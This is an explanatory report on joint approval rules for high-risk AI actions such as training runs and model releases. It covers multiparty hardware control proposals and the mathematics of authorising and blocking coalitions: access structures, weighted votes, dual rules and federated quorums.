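# Joint approval rules for high-risk AI actions: which coalitions can authorise and which can block

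## What a joint approval rule is and why it is proposed for AI

A joint approval rule allows a high-risk action only when enough members of a fixed group of people or organisations agree to it. A cheque that needs two signatures works this way. In artificial intelligence (AI), the rule would mainly cover starting a large training run, which may take months of computing to produce a new model, and releasing the finished model to customers or the public.

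At present the developer usually makes both decisions. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, write that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. If no party can decide alone, the developer's judgement that a run is safe becomes one approval among several, and the developer has to convince somebody else before the run starts. Other parties can also delay the run, in some cases by doing nothing.

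A *party* is a person or body whose approval or objection the rule counts. A *coalition* is any set of parties, even a set of one, and its members need not have agreed to act together. An *authorising coalition* is one whose joint approval is enough for the action to go ahead. A *blocking coalition* is one that can stop the action if all its members withhold approval, because the remaining parties are not enough to authorise it. The *approval rule* specifies every coalition that can authorise the action.

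### A running example

Take a developer D that wants to start a training run, a regulator R, and three auditors A1, A2 and A3. The run needs the approval of D, of R and of at least two auditors. Three coalitions are just large enough:

- D, R, A1 and A2
- D, R, A1 and A3
- D, R, A2 and A3

Each of these is a *minimal authorising coalition*, meaning that it can no longer authorise the run if any member leaves. All five parties together can also authorise the run, but they are not a minimal coalition because one auditor could leave. The regulator and the three auditors cannot authorise it without D, which is right because nobody else should be able to start D's training run against its will.

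D and R are both *veto holders*, meaning that either can block the run alone. It takes two auditors to block the run, because if only one refuses, the other two can still sign. The example is invented, but both kinds of power recur in real proposals. One is the veto of a party whose consent is required, and the other is the vote of a party whom others can replace.

The number of parties matters little unless they are independent. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) groups everything under common administration, key ownership or organisational control into one "trust domain", even if a diagram shows several separate approvers. (The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, written at a security company that applies the method to its own protocol.) If one firm owned both auditors A1 and A2, it could satisfy the two-auditor requirement alone.

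### How approval differs from advice, reporting and penalties

Under a joint approval rule, D cannot start the run until the outsiders whose approval it requires have agreed. Much existing oversight involves outsiders without giving them a place in the approval rule. If the auditors only advise, D can read their objection and start anyway. If D only has to report the run to R, R may learn about it before it starts, but D does not need R's approval. If R can only impose a fine afterwards, the threat may deter D, but if D goes ahead, the model will already exist by the time R acts.

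Rosenbacke and colleagues likewise define control to exclude merely being able to warn, audit, publish a report or recommend a stop. They give the example of a rocket launch, where every station answers in turn and one "no-go" holds the rocket, so every station is a veto holder in the terms above.

Auditing is the easiest of these to confuse with approval. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for independent auditors who review a company's confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. This is assurance, which can be valuable even if the auditor has no power to stop a run. An auditor in the running example does the same work and also decides whether to sign.

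Filing requirements are harder to classify. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a survey that sorts governance capacity into tiers, uses one criterion for approval, licensing or filing requirements on deployment and another for published safety-testing records. The separation is sensible, but the first criterion still combines requirements that make an office a party to the decision with others that might not. A duty to file papers does so only if the office may refuse them and the developer must wait for its answer after filing.

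The usual argument for requiring approval in advance is based on other industries. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) points to airworthiness certificates for aircraft and regulatory approval for medicines, and argues that without a comparable step for AI, regulators can only react after deployment. These precedents support prior approval in general. They give less support for sharing approval among many parties, because a rule that requires a manufacturer to get one regulator's consent involves only two parties.

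The case for requiring approval in advance is strongest where nobody can undo the action. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers, but it cannot recall copies of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) once other people have downloaded them. Penalties also fail against some actors. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), who propose security hardware for AI chips in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, mention terrorist organisations that are indifferent to punishment and powerful states that can resist it. They prefer prevention in such cases, but concede that whoever sets preventive rules can very easily exert great power over how others use their machines.

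### The 2024 proposal for multiparty control

Later writers have built on the version of the idea published in February 2024. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) examined how governments might use computing hardware to oversee AI. One of their suggestions was to prevent risky training runs "via multiparty control", with several parties, or a governing third party, holding what they called the metaphorical start switch. Digital "votes" and "vetoes" would determine who may use large amounts of computing power, both for training models and for running finished ones (inference).

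Engineers would modify the chips' hardware and software so that a workload starts only after every required party has signed it cryptographically with its own secret key. Within one country, these parties could include government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Sastry and colleagues added that the parties should have incentives to judge the risk accurately. A regulator that is blamed for every accident but gets no credit for useful models has a reason to refuse too often, and an auditor whose income depends on the developer has a reason to sign.

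The choice of rule was left open, and it makes a large difference. If the chips require every signature, every signatory has a veto. In the running example, A3 could then stop a run that D, R, A1 and A2 had all approved.

Sastry and colleagues used nuclear weapons as a precedent. A permissive action link is a security system that keeps a weapon locked until more than one authorised person has acted to unlock it. They credited such systems with reducing the risk of error or malice and making people more accountable for the decision. This seems an apt model for the lock itself, but a weaker one for the people who control it. Officers who unlock a weapon serve one government, while a developer, a regulator and an auditor answer to different employers and may want different outcomes. A weapon should also stay locked almost all the time, whereas a developer trains models as its ordinary business,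 so every refusal or long silence holds up its work.

Sastry and colleagues called the proposal speculative and thought that perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it. They described enforcement through chips in general as unproven, and said they differed widely on which of the paper's mechanisms would be desirable at all.

Haydn Belfield, one of those authors, soon took the idea further. His *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) listed multiparty control among the features that states could require in advanced chips under an international agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He likened it to distributing a veto and meant it to counter smuggling, since a diverted chip is of little use to a buyer who cannot obtain the approvals. His plan for domestic regulation does not depend on such chips. Developers would at first notify the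 government of a planned run, later submit a risk assessment, and in time might need the regulator's approval before starting, as they would for a rocket launch or certain high-risk biological experiments. Approval could also be required before release. This is about the simplest form of joint approval rule, since D and R are the only parties.

Petrie and colleagues describe chips that could require several states, rather than auditors, to approve a large new training run. The necessary licence could come from any one of a set of governments, from a majority of them, or from all of them. If one licence is enough, a developer refused by one government can apply to another, so no government in a set of two or more can block the run alone. If all the governments must approve, any one of them can block it.

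A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), considers a mutual veto between states over AI development or deployment. The report predicts that states would seldom use it. A country that had fallen behind could use the threat of a veto to bargain with the leading countries, asking them to slow down or share their technology.

The international versions address a problem that a rule for one company cannot solve. In September 2026 the heads of the largest AI laboratories said publicly that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that each company can slow only its own work. If R and the auditors stop D while its competitors continue without such a rule, the world may be little safer and D will have fallen behind.

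The most recent review of the hardware, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), found no prototype of multiparty control, which it compares to the "two-person rule" for launching nuclear weapons. The review assessed twenty mechanisms and rated this one speculative, the lowest of its four grades. It lists several open questions, including how to manage the keys, what to do when a signatory does not respond, and how to select the signatories.

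### Lone actors, secrets and too many vetoes

Sastry and colleagues gave arguments for and against shared control. The argument in favour is that it makes it harder for a lone actor to do something that harms everyone else. When many actors can each go ahead alone, the one who most underestimates the danger tends to decide for all of them, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. In the running example, an overconfident D still has to persuade R and two auditors, and a careless auditor cannot approve the run alone.

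However, the parties must know enough about a planned run to judge it, and the developer may regard those details as trade secrets. Some details may also be sensitive for individuals. Each additional voter increases the risk of a leak. Sastry and colleagues concluded that someone would have to define very carefully what the voters see. They also suggested research into zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that could let a developer prove a claim about a run without disclosing the underlying data. That could work for a claim such as "this run stays below a given amount of computing". It is harder to see how it would settle whether the finished model will be dangerous, which is closer to what R and the auditors want to know.

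The most serious objection is that a joint approval rule takes power from the lone developer but gives a great deal of it to everyone whose approval is required. Sastry and colleagues warned that such a party could block valuable technical advances, and that well-meant efforts to give many stakeholders a veto have in the past obstructed the goals they were supposed to serve. Even veto holders acting in good faith could block harmless runs. If each would approve a harmless run 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, five of them would all approve it about 77 per cent of the time, and ten only about 60 per cent. A veto holder acting in bad faith could also demand unrelated concessions in return for approval.

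One answer is to have fewer vetoes, so the running example requires approval from only two of the three auditors. Another is to apply the rule to fewer actions. Sastry and colleagues would exclude small-scale computing and use controls of this kind only for risks that justify acting in advance. Petrie and colleagues suggest a "baseline ruleset", a list of computations that a chip would carry out whatever the licensing authority decided, because they are too small to be dangerous or experts know them to be safe. They admit that mistakes in the baseline would be hard to correct, and that people may discover a model's dangers long after adding it to the list.

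Joint approval can also guard against abuse by making training harder to restrict, which is the opposite effect of a veto over training. Petrie and colleagues propose that several major states must approve any restriction that the chips enforce, so that no state could impose its politics on the others. Any of those states could then block a restriction by refusing to sign, and training would continue. Requiring the same number of signatures can therefore favour caution or freedom to act, depending on whether they are needed to allow training or to restrict it.

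Appeals offer a remedy after a refusal. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a paper on institutional vetoes, warns that a veto nobody can revise becomes a means of suppression. It recommends appeal to a higher authority independent of the original body, stated conditions for lifting the veto, and a date for reviewing it. Any such appeal changes the approval rule, and the designer has to decide how. If the appeal body can overrule R, then R no longer holds a veto, because D, two auditors and the appeal body can authorise the run without R. If the appeal body can only send the case back, R keeps its veto and D gets a second hearing.

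## Which coalitions can authorise

Each of the five parties in the running example is either in a coalition or out of it, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible coalitions, including the empty one. An approval rule must specify which of the 32 can authorise an action. With ten parties there would be 1,024 coalitions, too many to list in practice. A shorter description is possible if any coalition that can authorise an action can still do so after another party joins.

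Let P be the set of all parties and W the family of coalitions that can authorise. W is *monotone* if adding parties to a coalition in W always gives another coalition in W. Cryptographers call such a family a monotone access structure, and voting theorists call it a simple game. Voting theorists usually exclude trivial cases by also requiring that P can authorise and the empty coalition cannot.

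In the running example, an authorising coalition must include D, R and at least two of the three auditors. There are three ways to choose two auditors and one way to choose all three, so four of the 32 coalitions can authorise the run.

The three minimal authorising coalitions describe this rule completely, because a coalition can authorise exactly when it contains at least one of them. Any coalition that contains one is sufficient by monotonicity. Conversely, any authorising coalition can be reduced to a minimal one by removing, one at a time, members it can authorise without. This process must end because the coalition is finite. A statute or contract therefore needs to name only the minimal coalitions.

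### Secret sharing and simple games

Cryptographers arrived at access structures by studying how to divide a secret, such as a key, among several people. In 1979, Adi Shamir and George Blakley each published a threshold scheme, in which any k of the n people can reconstruct the secret by combining their shares, while fewer than k learn nothing about it. Ito, Saito and Nishizeki extended this in 1987 to any monotone family of "qualified" groups. Benaloh and Leichter gave a simpler method in *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions* (1990). They wrote the family as a logical formula and used the formula to split the secret.

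Simmons, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, used the two-man rule for access to nuclear weapons as his model in *How to (Really) Share a Secret* (1990). He argued that if no person or device in a system deserves unconditional trust, only redundancy can make the system more trustworthy than its parts. For people, this means requiring at least two to agree. But he thought a threshold that only counts people was too crude for real organisations, where authority differs between ranks and between nations.

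Voting theorists had studied the same object for longer. In their 1944 book on game theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out to classify all simple games (Gvozdeva and Slinko, 2018, *Weighted and Roughly Weighted Simple Games*). Cryptographers' qualified groups are equivalent to voting theorists' winning coalitions, so results proved in one field hold in the other. Enforcement differs, though. An unauthorised group lacks the information to open a shared secret, whereas a developer that loses a vote can still start its training run unless something stops it.

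### Thresholds and weighted votes

Under a *threshold rule*, any k of n parties can authorise. All three versions of the chip licence that Petrie and colleagues describe use threshold rules. With five governments, 31 of the 32 coalitions can authorise if one licence is enough, 16 if the rule requires a majority, and only one if it requires all five. Designers can also apply a threshold to switching chips off. Ansari notes that concentrating the power to disable chips remotely would give its holder leverage that many states would reject. Some proposals would require several independent jurisdictions to agree first, but these are only concepts.

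A threshold treats the parties as interchangeable. That is reasonable for three auditors who do the same work, but not for a developer and a regulator. If any four of the five parties in the running example could authorise the run, there would be six authorising coalitions instead of four. One of the two extra coalitions leaves out R, and the other leaves out D. The coalition without D would let outsiders start the developer's run without its approval.

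*Weighted voting* gives each party a number of points, and some parties can have more than others. A coalition can authorise if its points add up to at least a fixed quota. *Representation-Compatible Power Indices* (2015) gives shareholder meetings, with one vote per ordinary share, as the common case, and also cites the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. An international body that licensed training runs might weight each state's vote by the computing capacity on its territory.

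Suppose four states in such a body had 5, 3, 2 and 1 points and the quota were 7. The largest state could authorise a run with either of the next two. The other three have only 6 points together, so the largest state holds a veto. The smallest state's vote can never change the outcome, because every coalition that reaches 7 with it also reaches 7 without it. Voting theorists call such a party a dummy.

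The rule in the running example can also be expressed in points. D and R get three points each, each auditor gets one, and the quota is 8. D, R and two auditors have exactly 8, while D, R and one auditor have 7. If D or R is missing, the remaining parties have at most 6. The same four coalitions can authorise if the points are 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 with a quota of 6, or 100, 100, 1, 1 and 1 with a quota of 202. D's share of the points is a third in the first version and almost half in the last, but its power is the same. Anyone negotiating over points should therefore first work out which coalitions could authorise under them.

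*On minimum sum representations for weighted voting games* (Kurz, 2011) looks for the whole-number weights with the smallest total. For the running example these are 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. An auditor needs at least one point to count. D and R each need more points than any auditor, because replacing either of them with the third auditor turns an authorising coalition into an unauthorised one. Earlier work that Kurz cites found that the smallest set of weights is unique for up to seven voters, which makes it a convenient standard form for comparing two proposals.

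The United Nations Security Council has a rule of the same kind. Five of its fifteen members are permanent and hold vetoes, and a resolution needs nine votes in all. Leaving abstentions aside, Gvozdeva and Slinko represent this by giving each permanent member seven points and each other member one, with a quota of 39. If one permanent member withholds its vote, the other fourteen have only 38 points in total.

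### Quotas per group and nested rules

Simmons imagined a treaty under which an action needs approval from two members of a Russian control team and two members of an American one. Extra Russian approvals cannot replace a missing American one. He called such schemes, which set a separate quota for each group, compartmented. An AI deployment might similarly need approval from two of three national regulators and two of three auditors. The running example is also a grouped rule, with D and R each forming a group of one.

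Group quotas make sense when the groups know different things or answer to different interests. Once two regulators have checked an action, a third may add little, but an auditor may have tested something the regulators did not.

*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026), a design for authorising changes in AI systems, combines several of these forms. A set of evaluators votes on each proposed change, and approval depends on a quorum, on a required diversity among the evaluators and on veto rights for some of them. The quorum rises with the risk of the change. In the terms used here, each class of risk has its own access structure, much as a regulator might require one auditor for a modest training run and two for a very large one. (The design also counts active rejections, which a list of authorising coalitions cannot record.)

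In a *nested rule* the parties have ranks, and a senior party can take the place of a junior one. Simmons gave the example of a bank vault that either two vice-presidents or three senior tellers can open. If only those combinations worked, one vice-president and two tellers could not open it, which he thought the bank would probably find unacceptable. A nested rule lets the vice-president count as the third teller. Gvozdeva, Hameed and Slinko (2011), in *Hierarchical Simple Games*, define the general form: a coalition can authorise if it has enough members from the top rank, or a larger number from the top two ranks, and so on. An AI version might accept the approval of two regulators, or of any three bodies from among the regulators and auditors.

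A stricter form requires a coalition to meet every one of these conditions. Gvozdeva and colleagues cite the Security Council, where approval needs all five permanent members and nine members in total. The running example also has this form, since it needs both D and R and at least four parties in total. The same rule can therefore be weighted, grouped and nested at once. These are ways of writing a rule down, and the choice between them matters mainly because some rules cannot be written in every form.

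### Formulas built from AND and OR

Logical formulas can express any monotone rule. Join the members of each minimal authorising coalition with AND, then join the results with OR. For the running example this gives:

(D AND R AND A1 AND A2) OR (D AND R AND A1 AND A3) OR (D AND R AND A2 AND A3)

A shorter version is "D AND R AND at least two of A1, A2, A3". Benaloh and Leichter allow such threshold terms inside formulas and note that quite different formulas can describe the same access structure. A rule that needs any five of ten parties has 252 minimal coalitions, but one threshold term covers them all.

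Formulas are also a good way to test an amendment. Suppose an international inspectorate I joins the running example, and somebody proposes that the run should need D, R and either two auditors or one auditor together with I. This is the same as "D AND R AND at least two of A1, A2, A3, I", so the inspectorate would be a fourth auditor, even though the proposal's wording makes its role look special.

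An appeal body B that can overrule the regulator changes the formula to "D AND (R OR B) AND at least two of A1, A2, A3".

Benaloh and Leichter show by a counting argument that, as the number of parties grows, most monotone rules have no formula of manageable length. This limits cryptographers who want a general method, but it should matter much less to the designer of an approval rule, because a rule that takes pages to write down would be a poor one for the parties who have to follow it.

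### Rules that no points can express

Points are attractive because they reduce a rule to a few numbers and an addition. For some simple rules, though, no points exist.

Take two regulators, R1 and R2, and two auditors, A1 and A2. Leave the developer aside, and suppose that a deployment needs at least one regulator and at least one auditor. Now suppose that somebody has found points r1, r2, a1 and a2 and a quota q that express this rule. R1 and A1 can authorise together, and so can R2 and A2:

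- r1 + a1 ≥ q
- r2 + a2 ≥ q

Adding these gives r1 + r2 + a1 + a2 ≥ 2q. But the two regulators cannot authorise without an auditor, and the two auditors cannot authorise without a regulator:

- r1 + r2 < q
- a1 + a2 < q

Adding these gives r1 + r2 + a1 + a2 < 2q. The sum cannot be both at least 2q and less than 2q, so no such points exist. Fractions or very large numbers would not help, because the argument holds for points of any size.

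A fixed number of points cannot represent a regulator's value, because that value depends on who else is in the coalition. A coalition that has only auditors needs a regulator before it can authorise the action, and another auditor would not help, whereas one that has only regulators needs an auditor.

Some approval rules cannot be reproduced by giving each party a fixed number of points and requiring a minimum total. Benaloh and Leichter proved this for a rule in which either A and B together or C and D together can reconstruct a secret. The same rule would apply to AI if two countries each had a regulator and an auditor, and the pair from either country could license a chip. Any points that let both of these pairs license the chip would also let some pair with one member from each country do so. Gvozdeva and Slinko report that every rule for fewer than four parties can be expressed in points,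 so this problem arises only with four or more.

The contradiction arose because two authorising pairs, R1 with A1 and R2 with A2, became two unauthorised pairs when they swapped a member. Gvozdeva and Slinko describe the general test, under which a rule has weights if and only if no collection of authorising coalitions can turn into an equal number of unauthorised ones through such exchanges. Calvin Elgot found the test first, and Alan Taylor and William Zwicker later found it independently. For most rules without weights, two coalitions are enough to show that no weights exist. According to Freixas, Freixas and Kurz, some of the deepest results on the question came from research on switching functions in the late 1950s and early 1960s, because a logic gate that adds up weighted inputs poses the same problem.

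The test shows that points cannot express a rule that sets quotas for two separate groups, if each quota is at least one and smaller than its group. A coalition that just meets both quotas can give another such coalition a regulator in exchange for an auditor, which leaves the first a regulator short and the second an auditor short, so neither can authorise. Points therefore cannot express "two of three regulators and two of three auditors", or Simmons's treaty if each team has at least three members. The running example avoids this problem because D and R are indispensable and only the auditors can replace one another.

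Letting the appeal body, B, stand in for R is a reasonable amendment, but it turns a rule that worked with points of 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1 into one that no points can express. The rule now allows substitution in two groups, between R and B and among the auditors. Suppose D, R, A1 and A2 form one authorising coalition, and D, B, A1 and A3 form another. If they exchange A2 for B, neither can authorise, because the first has only one auditor and the second has neither R nor B.

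Nested rules can also have no weights, even though their parties are clearly ranked. "Two regulators, or any three approvals" works with three points for each regulator, two for each auditor and a quota of 6. If the rule requires four approvals instead of three, no weights work, provided there are at least four auditors. Two regulators can authorise, and so can four auditors, but the same six parties can regroup into two coalitions of one regulator and two auditors, neither of which can authorise. Gvozdeva and colleagues report that nested rules with more than two ranks usually have no weights.

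Rules with weights become proportionally rarer as the number of parties grows. Kurz counted 117 of them for five parties and about 993 million for nine, treating rules that differ only in the parties' names as one. He compared them with the rules under which the parties can be ranked so that replacing a party in an authorising coalition with a higher-ranked one never makes the coalition insufficient. With up to five parties, every such rule has weights. With nine, there are about 284 billion such rules, and only about one in 286 has weights.

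These counts don't show which rules people would want, and most of the 284 billion are probably of no practical use. The rules for four or five parties that a single weighted vote can't express are more worrying because they include ordinary ones, such as requiring approval from at least one of two regulators and at least one of two auditors. The remedy is to count the regulators and auditors separately and approve only if both totals reach their quotas. Any monotone rule can be written as a set of weighted votes, all of which a coalition must win, although the set may be long for complicated rules.

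### When an additional approval does harm

Monotonicity follows almost automatically in secret sharing, because a group that can already reconstruct a secret can ignore an extra share. Benaloh and Leichter found it hard to imagine a meaningful scheme without this property. For approvals, whoever drafts the rule chooses whether to make it monotone, and doing so is usually sensible. If A3's signature could undo an approval that D, R, A1 and A2 had already given, A3 could stop the run by voting for it, and the others would have a reason to keep A3 from voting.

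A drafter can break monotonicity by accident. Suppose that, to ensure diversity, a rule says no country may supply more than half of the approvals. One American and one British approval satisfy the rule, but adding a second American approval raises the American share to two-thirds, so the coalition fails. Requiring approvals from at least two countries serves much the same purpose and stays monotone, since a new approval can never reduce the number of countries.

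Conflicts of interest are harder to handle because the rule may be meant to let an added party invalidate an approval. If A3 owns shares in D, and a statute voids any approval in which a party with a financial interest took part, then D, R, A1 and A2 can authorise the run, but all five parties together cannot. The list of minimal coalitions no longer describes the rule, because a coalition that contains one of them may be unable to authorise the run.

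The usual solution is to settle eligibility before anyone votes. A body decides which auditors may take part in the decision, and the run then needs approval from D, R and at least two of the eligible auditors. For any fixed list of eligible auditors, this rule is monotone. If A3's conflict emerges only after the vote, the parties can remove its signature and count again. The approval still stands if D, R, A1 and A2 all signed, but not if A1 and A3 were the only auditors who did. If A1 and A2 based their own judgement on A3's tests, a recount is not enough and they need to review the run again.

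Excluding A3 also gives A1 and A2 a veto each, because the run then needs approval from both. If a second auditor drops out, nobody can authorise the run. A rule with an eligibility step therefore needs reserve auditors or a stated way to appoint replacements.

The rule must also specify who decides whether an auditor is eligible, and when. If D could disqualify auditors, it could remove the sceptical ones until only friendly reserves were left. If R could disqualify them, it could give the two auditors who share its doubts a veto. The decision is safer with a body that has no vote on the run, and that body should decide before any auditor has revealed a position. Otherwise, someone who dislikes the result could change it by challenging an auditor's independence.

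## Which coalitions can block

Removing A3 from the running example gives A1 and A2 a veto each, although neither gains a vote. A coalition's power to block depends only on whether the other parties could authorise the action without it. A rule's authorising coalitions therefore determine its blocking coalitions, and a statute that lists the two separately may contradict itself.

### Two tests for blocking

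There are two ways to check whether a coalition B can block:

- **Overlap test:** B has at least one member in every authorising coalition.
- **Removal test:** the parties outside B cannot authorise the action.

Under a monotone rule, the two tests always give the same result. If B fails the removal test, the parties outside B can authorise together. They form an authorising coalition with no member in B, so B also fails the overlap test. Conversely, if B fails the overlap test, some authorising coalition has no member in B. Because the rule is monotone, that coalition can still authorise when all the other parties outside B join it, so B also fails the removal test.

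Only the second half of this proof uses monotonicity, and without monotonicity the tests can give different results. Under the statute that voids any approval in which A3 took part, all five parties together cannot authorise the run. The empty coalition therefore blocks by the removal test, because all five parties remain outside it. But the run can still go ahead if A3 takes no part in the approval.

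The overlap test is easy to do by hand because it only requires checking the minimal authorising coalitions. In the running example, D and R each belong to all three, so either can block alone. A1 does not belong to the coalition of D, R, A2 and A3, so it cannot block alone. Each of the three coalitions includes A1 or A2, so those two can block together. The minimal blocking coalitions are therefore {D}, {R} and any two auditors.

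### Unauthorised, left over or blocking

Blocking coalitions are easy to confuse with coalitions that cannot authorise and with the parties left over when an authorising coalition has formed.

The parties outside an authorising coalition (its complement) can never block. They share no members with that coalition, so they fail the overlap test. When D, R, A1 and A2 approve the run, for example, only A3 is left, and it cannot block the run.

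A coalition that cannot authorise the run may or may not be able to block it. D and R together cannot authorise it without auditors, but either of them alone can block it. A3 alone can do neither. By the removal test, a coalition can block the run if and only if the remaining parties together cannot authorise it.

It follows that a rule always has as many blocking coalitions as unauthorised ones. The running example has 28 of each, but they are not the same 28. The 32 coalitions divide as follows:

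| | Can block | Cannot block |
|---|---|---|
| **Can authorise** | 4 (D, R and at least two auditors) | 0 |
| **Cannot authorise** | 24 | 4 (each auditor alone, and the empty coalition) |

Of the 24 coalitions that can block but not authorise, eight contain D but not R, and eight contain R but not D. Four contain both but have at most one auditor. The last four have two or three auditors but neither D nor R.

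So three-quarters of all coalitions can stop the run but cannot start it, which shows how heavily the rule favours the status quo. The chance of approval is not necessarily one in four, because some coalitions are much more likely to form than others.

### When separate groups can both approve

A k-of-n rule can make either authorising or blocking easier, depending on k. A coalition of b parties can block if fewer than k parties remain outside it, which means n − b < k. Blocking therefore takes at least n − k + 1 parties. For the three auditors, of whom two must sign, that is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2.

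With five parties, the 32 coalitions divide like this:

| Rule | Parties needed to block | Authorise and block | Only authorise | Only block | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 6 | 20 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 20 | 6 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 1 |

Under the 2-of-5 rule, 20 coalitions can authorise but not block. Suppose five national regulators use this rule to approve a model's release. Two of them approve access through the developer's own servers, on condition that the weights stay secret. Two others approve publishing the weights. Both approvals are valid, so the developer can choose the one it prefers.

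If the only question is whether to release the model, the approvals cannot conflict, but two regulators can still approve a release that the other three oppose. Letting two of the five approve an action would be a strange way to license a dangerous model, but it could be a reasonable way to authorise a pause in training if an unnecessary pause does little harm and failing to pause could do a great deal.

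Voting theorists call a rule *proper* if any two authorising coalitions share at least one member. Equivalently, every authorising coalition can also block. A k-of-n rule is proper if k is more than half of n. Any rule with a veto holder is proper too, because the veto holder belongs to every authorising coalition. The running example is therefore proper, and nobody can approve a conflicting plan for D's run without D.

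A rule is *strong* if, however the parties split into two camps, at least one camp can authorise. Under a strong rule, any coalition that can block can also authorise. The running example is not strong, because if D and A1 are on one side and R, A2 and A3 are on the other, neither side can authorise anything.

If such a split occurs over a training run, the run does not start, which is tolerable if waiting is safe. A split is more troublesome if the parties must choose between two courses of action and doing nothing is dangerous, for instance when they disagree about how to repair a model that hospitals already use.

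A rule that gives one party a veto and also requires another party's approval cannot be strong. If D holds a veto, the coalition of everyone except D cannot authorise. A strong rule would then have to let D authorise alone, which would give D the whole decision. Because D needs a veto over its own run, any rule that also requires somebody else's approval must leave some coalitions able to block but not to authorise, whatever quotas it uses.

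### The dual rule

The blocking coalitions of a rule form a family of their own, and adding a party to a blocking coalition never stops it from blocking. They can therefore serve as the authorising coalitions of another monotone rule, the *dual rule*. Csirmaz (2020), in *Secret sharing and duality*, defines the dual of an access structure as the complements of its unqualified sets, which by the removal test are the blocking coalitions. (He also calls every unqualified set "forbidden", a word used here only for coalitions that the designer has decided must never authorise.)

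Taking the dual twice gives back the original rule. A coalition C belongs to the dual of the dual exactly when its complement is not in the dual, meaning that the complement cannot block. By the removal test, the complement cannot block exactly when C can authorise. So an official who knows only which coalitions can block a run can work out which can authorise it.

If the rule is a logical formula, there is a quick way to find its dual. Replace every AND with OR, every OR with AND, and every "at least k of n" with "at least n − k + 1 of n". This works because a refusal by one part is enough to defeat an AND, whereas defeating an OR takes a refusal by every part. For the running example:

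- Authorise: D AND R AND at least two of A1, A2, A3
- Block: D OR R OR at least two of A1, A2, A3

The amendment lets an appeal body approve the run in R's place. The same method turns the approval condition "R OR the appeal body" into the blocking condition "R AND the appeal body", so R can still stop the run if the appeal body also refuses.

For weighted votes with whole-number points, the dual has the same points but a different quota. If the points add up to T and the quota is q, a coalition can block when it has at least T − q + 1 points. In the running example, the points are 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 9, and the quota is 8. Blocking therefore takes two points, so D alone, R alone or any two auditors can block. In the Security Council, the points given earlier add up to 45 and the quota is 39. Blocking takes seven points, so one permanent member or any seven elected members can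 block.

Petrie and colleagues propose that several states should have to approve any *restriction* on training. If four of five states must approve a restriction, any two can block it. The dual 2-of-5 rule, which looked lax for licensing a release, therefore determines which coalitions can keep training unrestricted.

A party that can never help to authorise an action can never help to block one either. Csirmaz proves that every participant matters in an access structure if and only if every participant matters in its dual. The smallest state in the earlier weighted example therefore cannot help to block, because its single point could never change the outcome. If a designer wants a party to be able to help stop a run without ever counting towards starting one, the rule must record objections separately from approvals.

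#### Rules that equal their own dual

Under the 3-of-5 rule, authorising and blocking each take at least three parties, so the same 16 coalitions can do both. Such a rule is *self-dual*, or equivalently, both proper and strong. Whenever the five parties split into two camps, exactly one camp can authorise.

A threshold rule is self-dual only if k equals n − k + 1, so n must be odd and k a bare majority. With four parties, a 2-of-4 rule lets two opposing pairs both authorise, and a 3-of-4 rule lets neither authorise. A casting vote solves this problem. For example, the chair can have two votes and the other three parties one each, with a quota of three. The chair's side then wins every two–two split, but the other three can still outvote the chair.

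Self-dual rules suit choices between two options that deserve equal treatment, but deciding whether to train or release a dangerous model is seldom such a choice. If a wrong approval could do more harm than a wrong refusal, there is good reason to make blocking easier than authorising.

#### A key for the blockers

Withholding approval can't stop a run that has already started, unless the run needs periodic re-approval. A designer might therefore give the blocking coalitions their own cryptographic key to halt a run in progress. The dual rule specifies who should be able to assemble that key. In the running example, D alone, R alone, or any two auditors together could do so.

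The second key need not require larger shares than the first. In linear secret-sharing schemes, which include all the explicit schemes known to be optimally efficient, a rule and its dual need shares of the same size relative to the secret. Whether this holds for every scheme is a long-standing open question. Csirmaz found a difference for a structure with 174 participants, but only in a model that tolerates negligible errors. Such a difference is unlikely to matter for a rule that covers a handful of auditors and regulators.

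### Blocking coalitions in real networks

The blocking coalitions of a five-party rule take a few minutes to find. They are harder to find in some payment networks, because no central body writes the rule. In Stellar and MobileCoin, the operator of each server, or node, chooses which other nodes must agree before that node accepts a new batch of transactions. Computer scientists call this a federated Byzantine agreement system. A *quorum* is a group of nodes that satisfies the requirements of all its members, so it can accept a batch without any other node. In this report's terms, a coalition can authorise if it contains a quorum.

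*The Sum of Its Parts* (Florian, Henningsen and colleagues, 2020) presents a program that finds every minimal blocking set in such a network. The paper defines blocking by the overlap test, but the program uses the removal test. It builds a candidate set node by node and checks whether any quorum remains once the set is removed from the network. If none does, the set blocks, and the program checks whether it would still block without each of its members. If a quorum remains, the program tries both adding the next node and leaving it out. It abandons a branch when adding all the nodes not yet considered would still not produce a blocking set.

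The number of candidates can double with each extra node. With shortcuts for symmetrical networks switched off, the analysis took more than an hour for networks with more than 23 interchangeable nodes, or more than 30 nodes grouped by organisation as in Stellar. Approval rules for AI are unlikely to involve that many parties.

#### How dependence creates a veto

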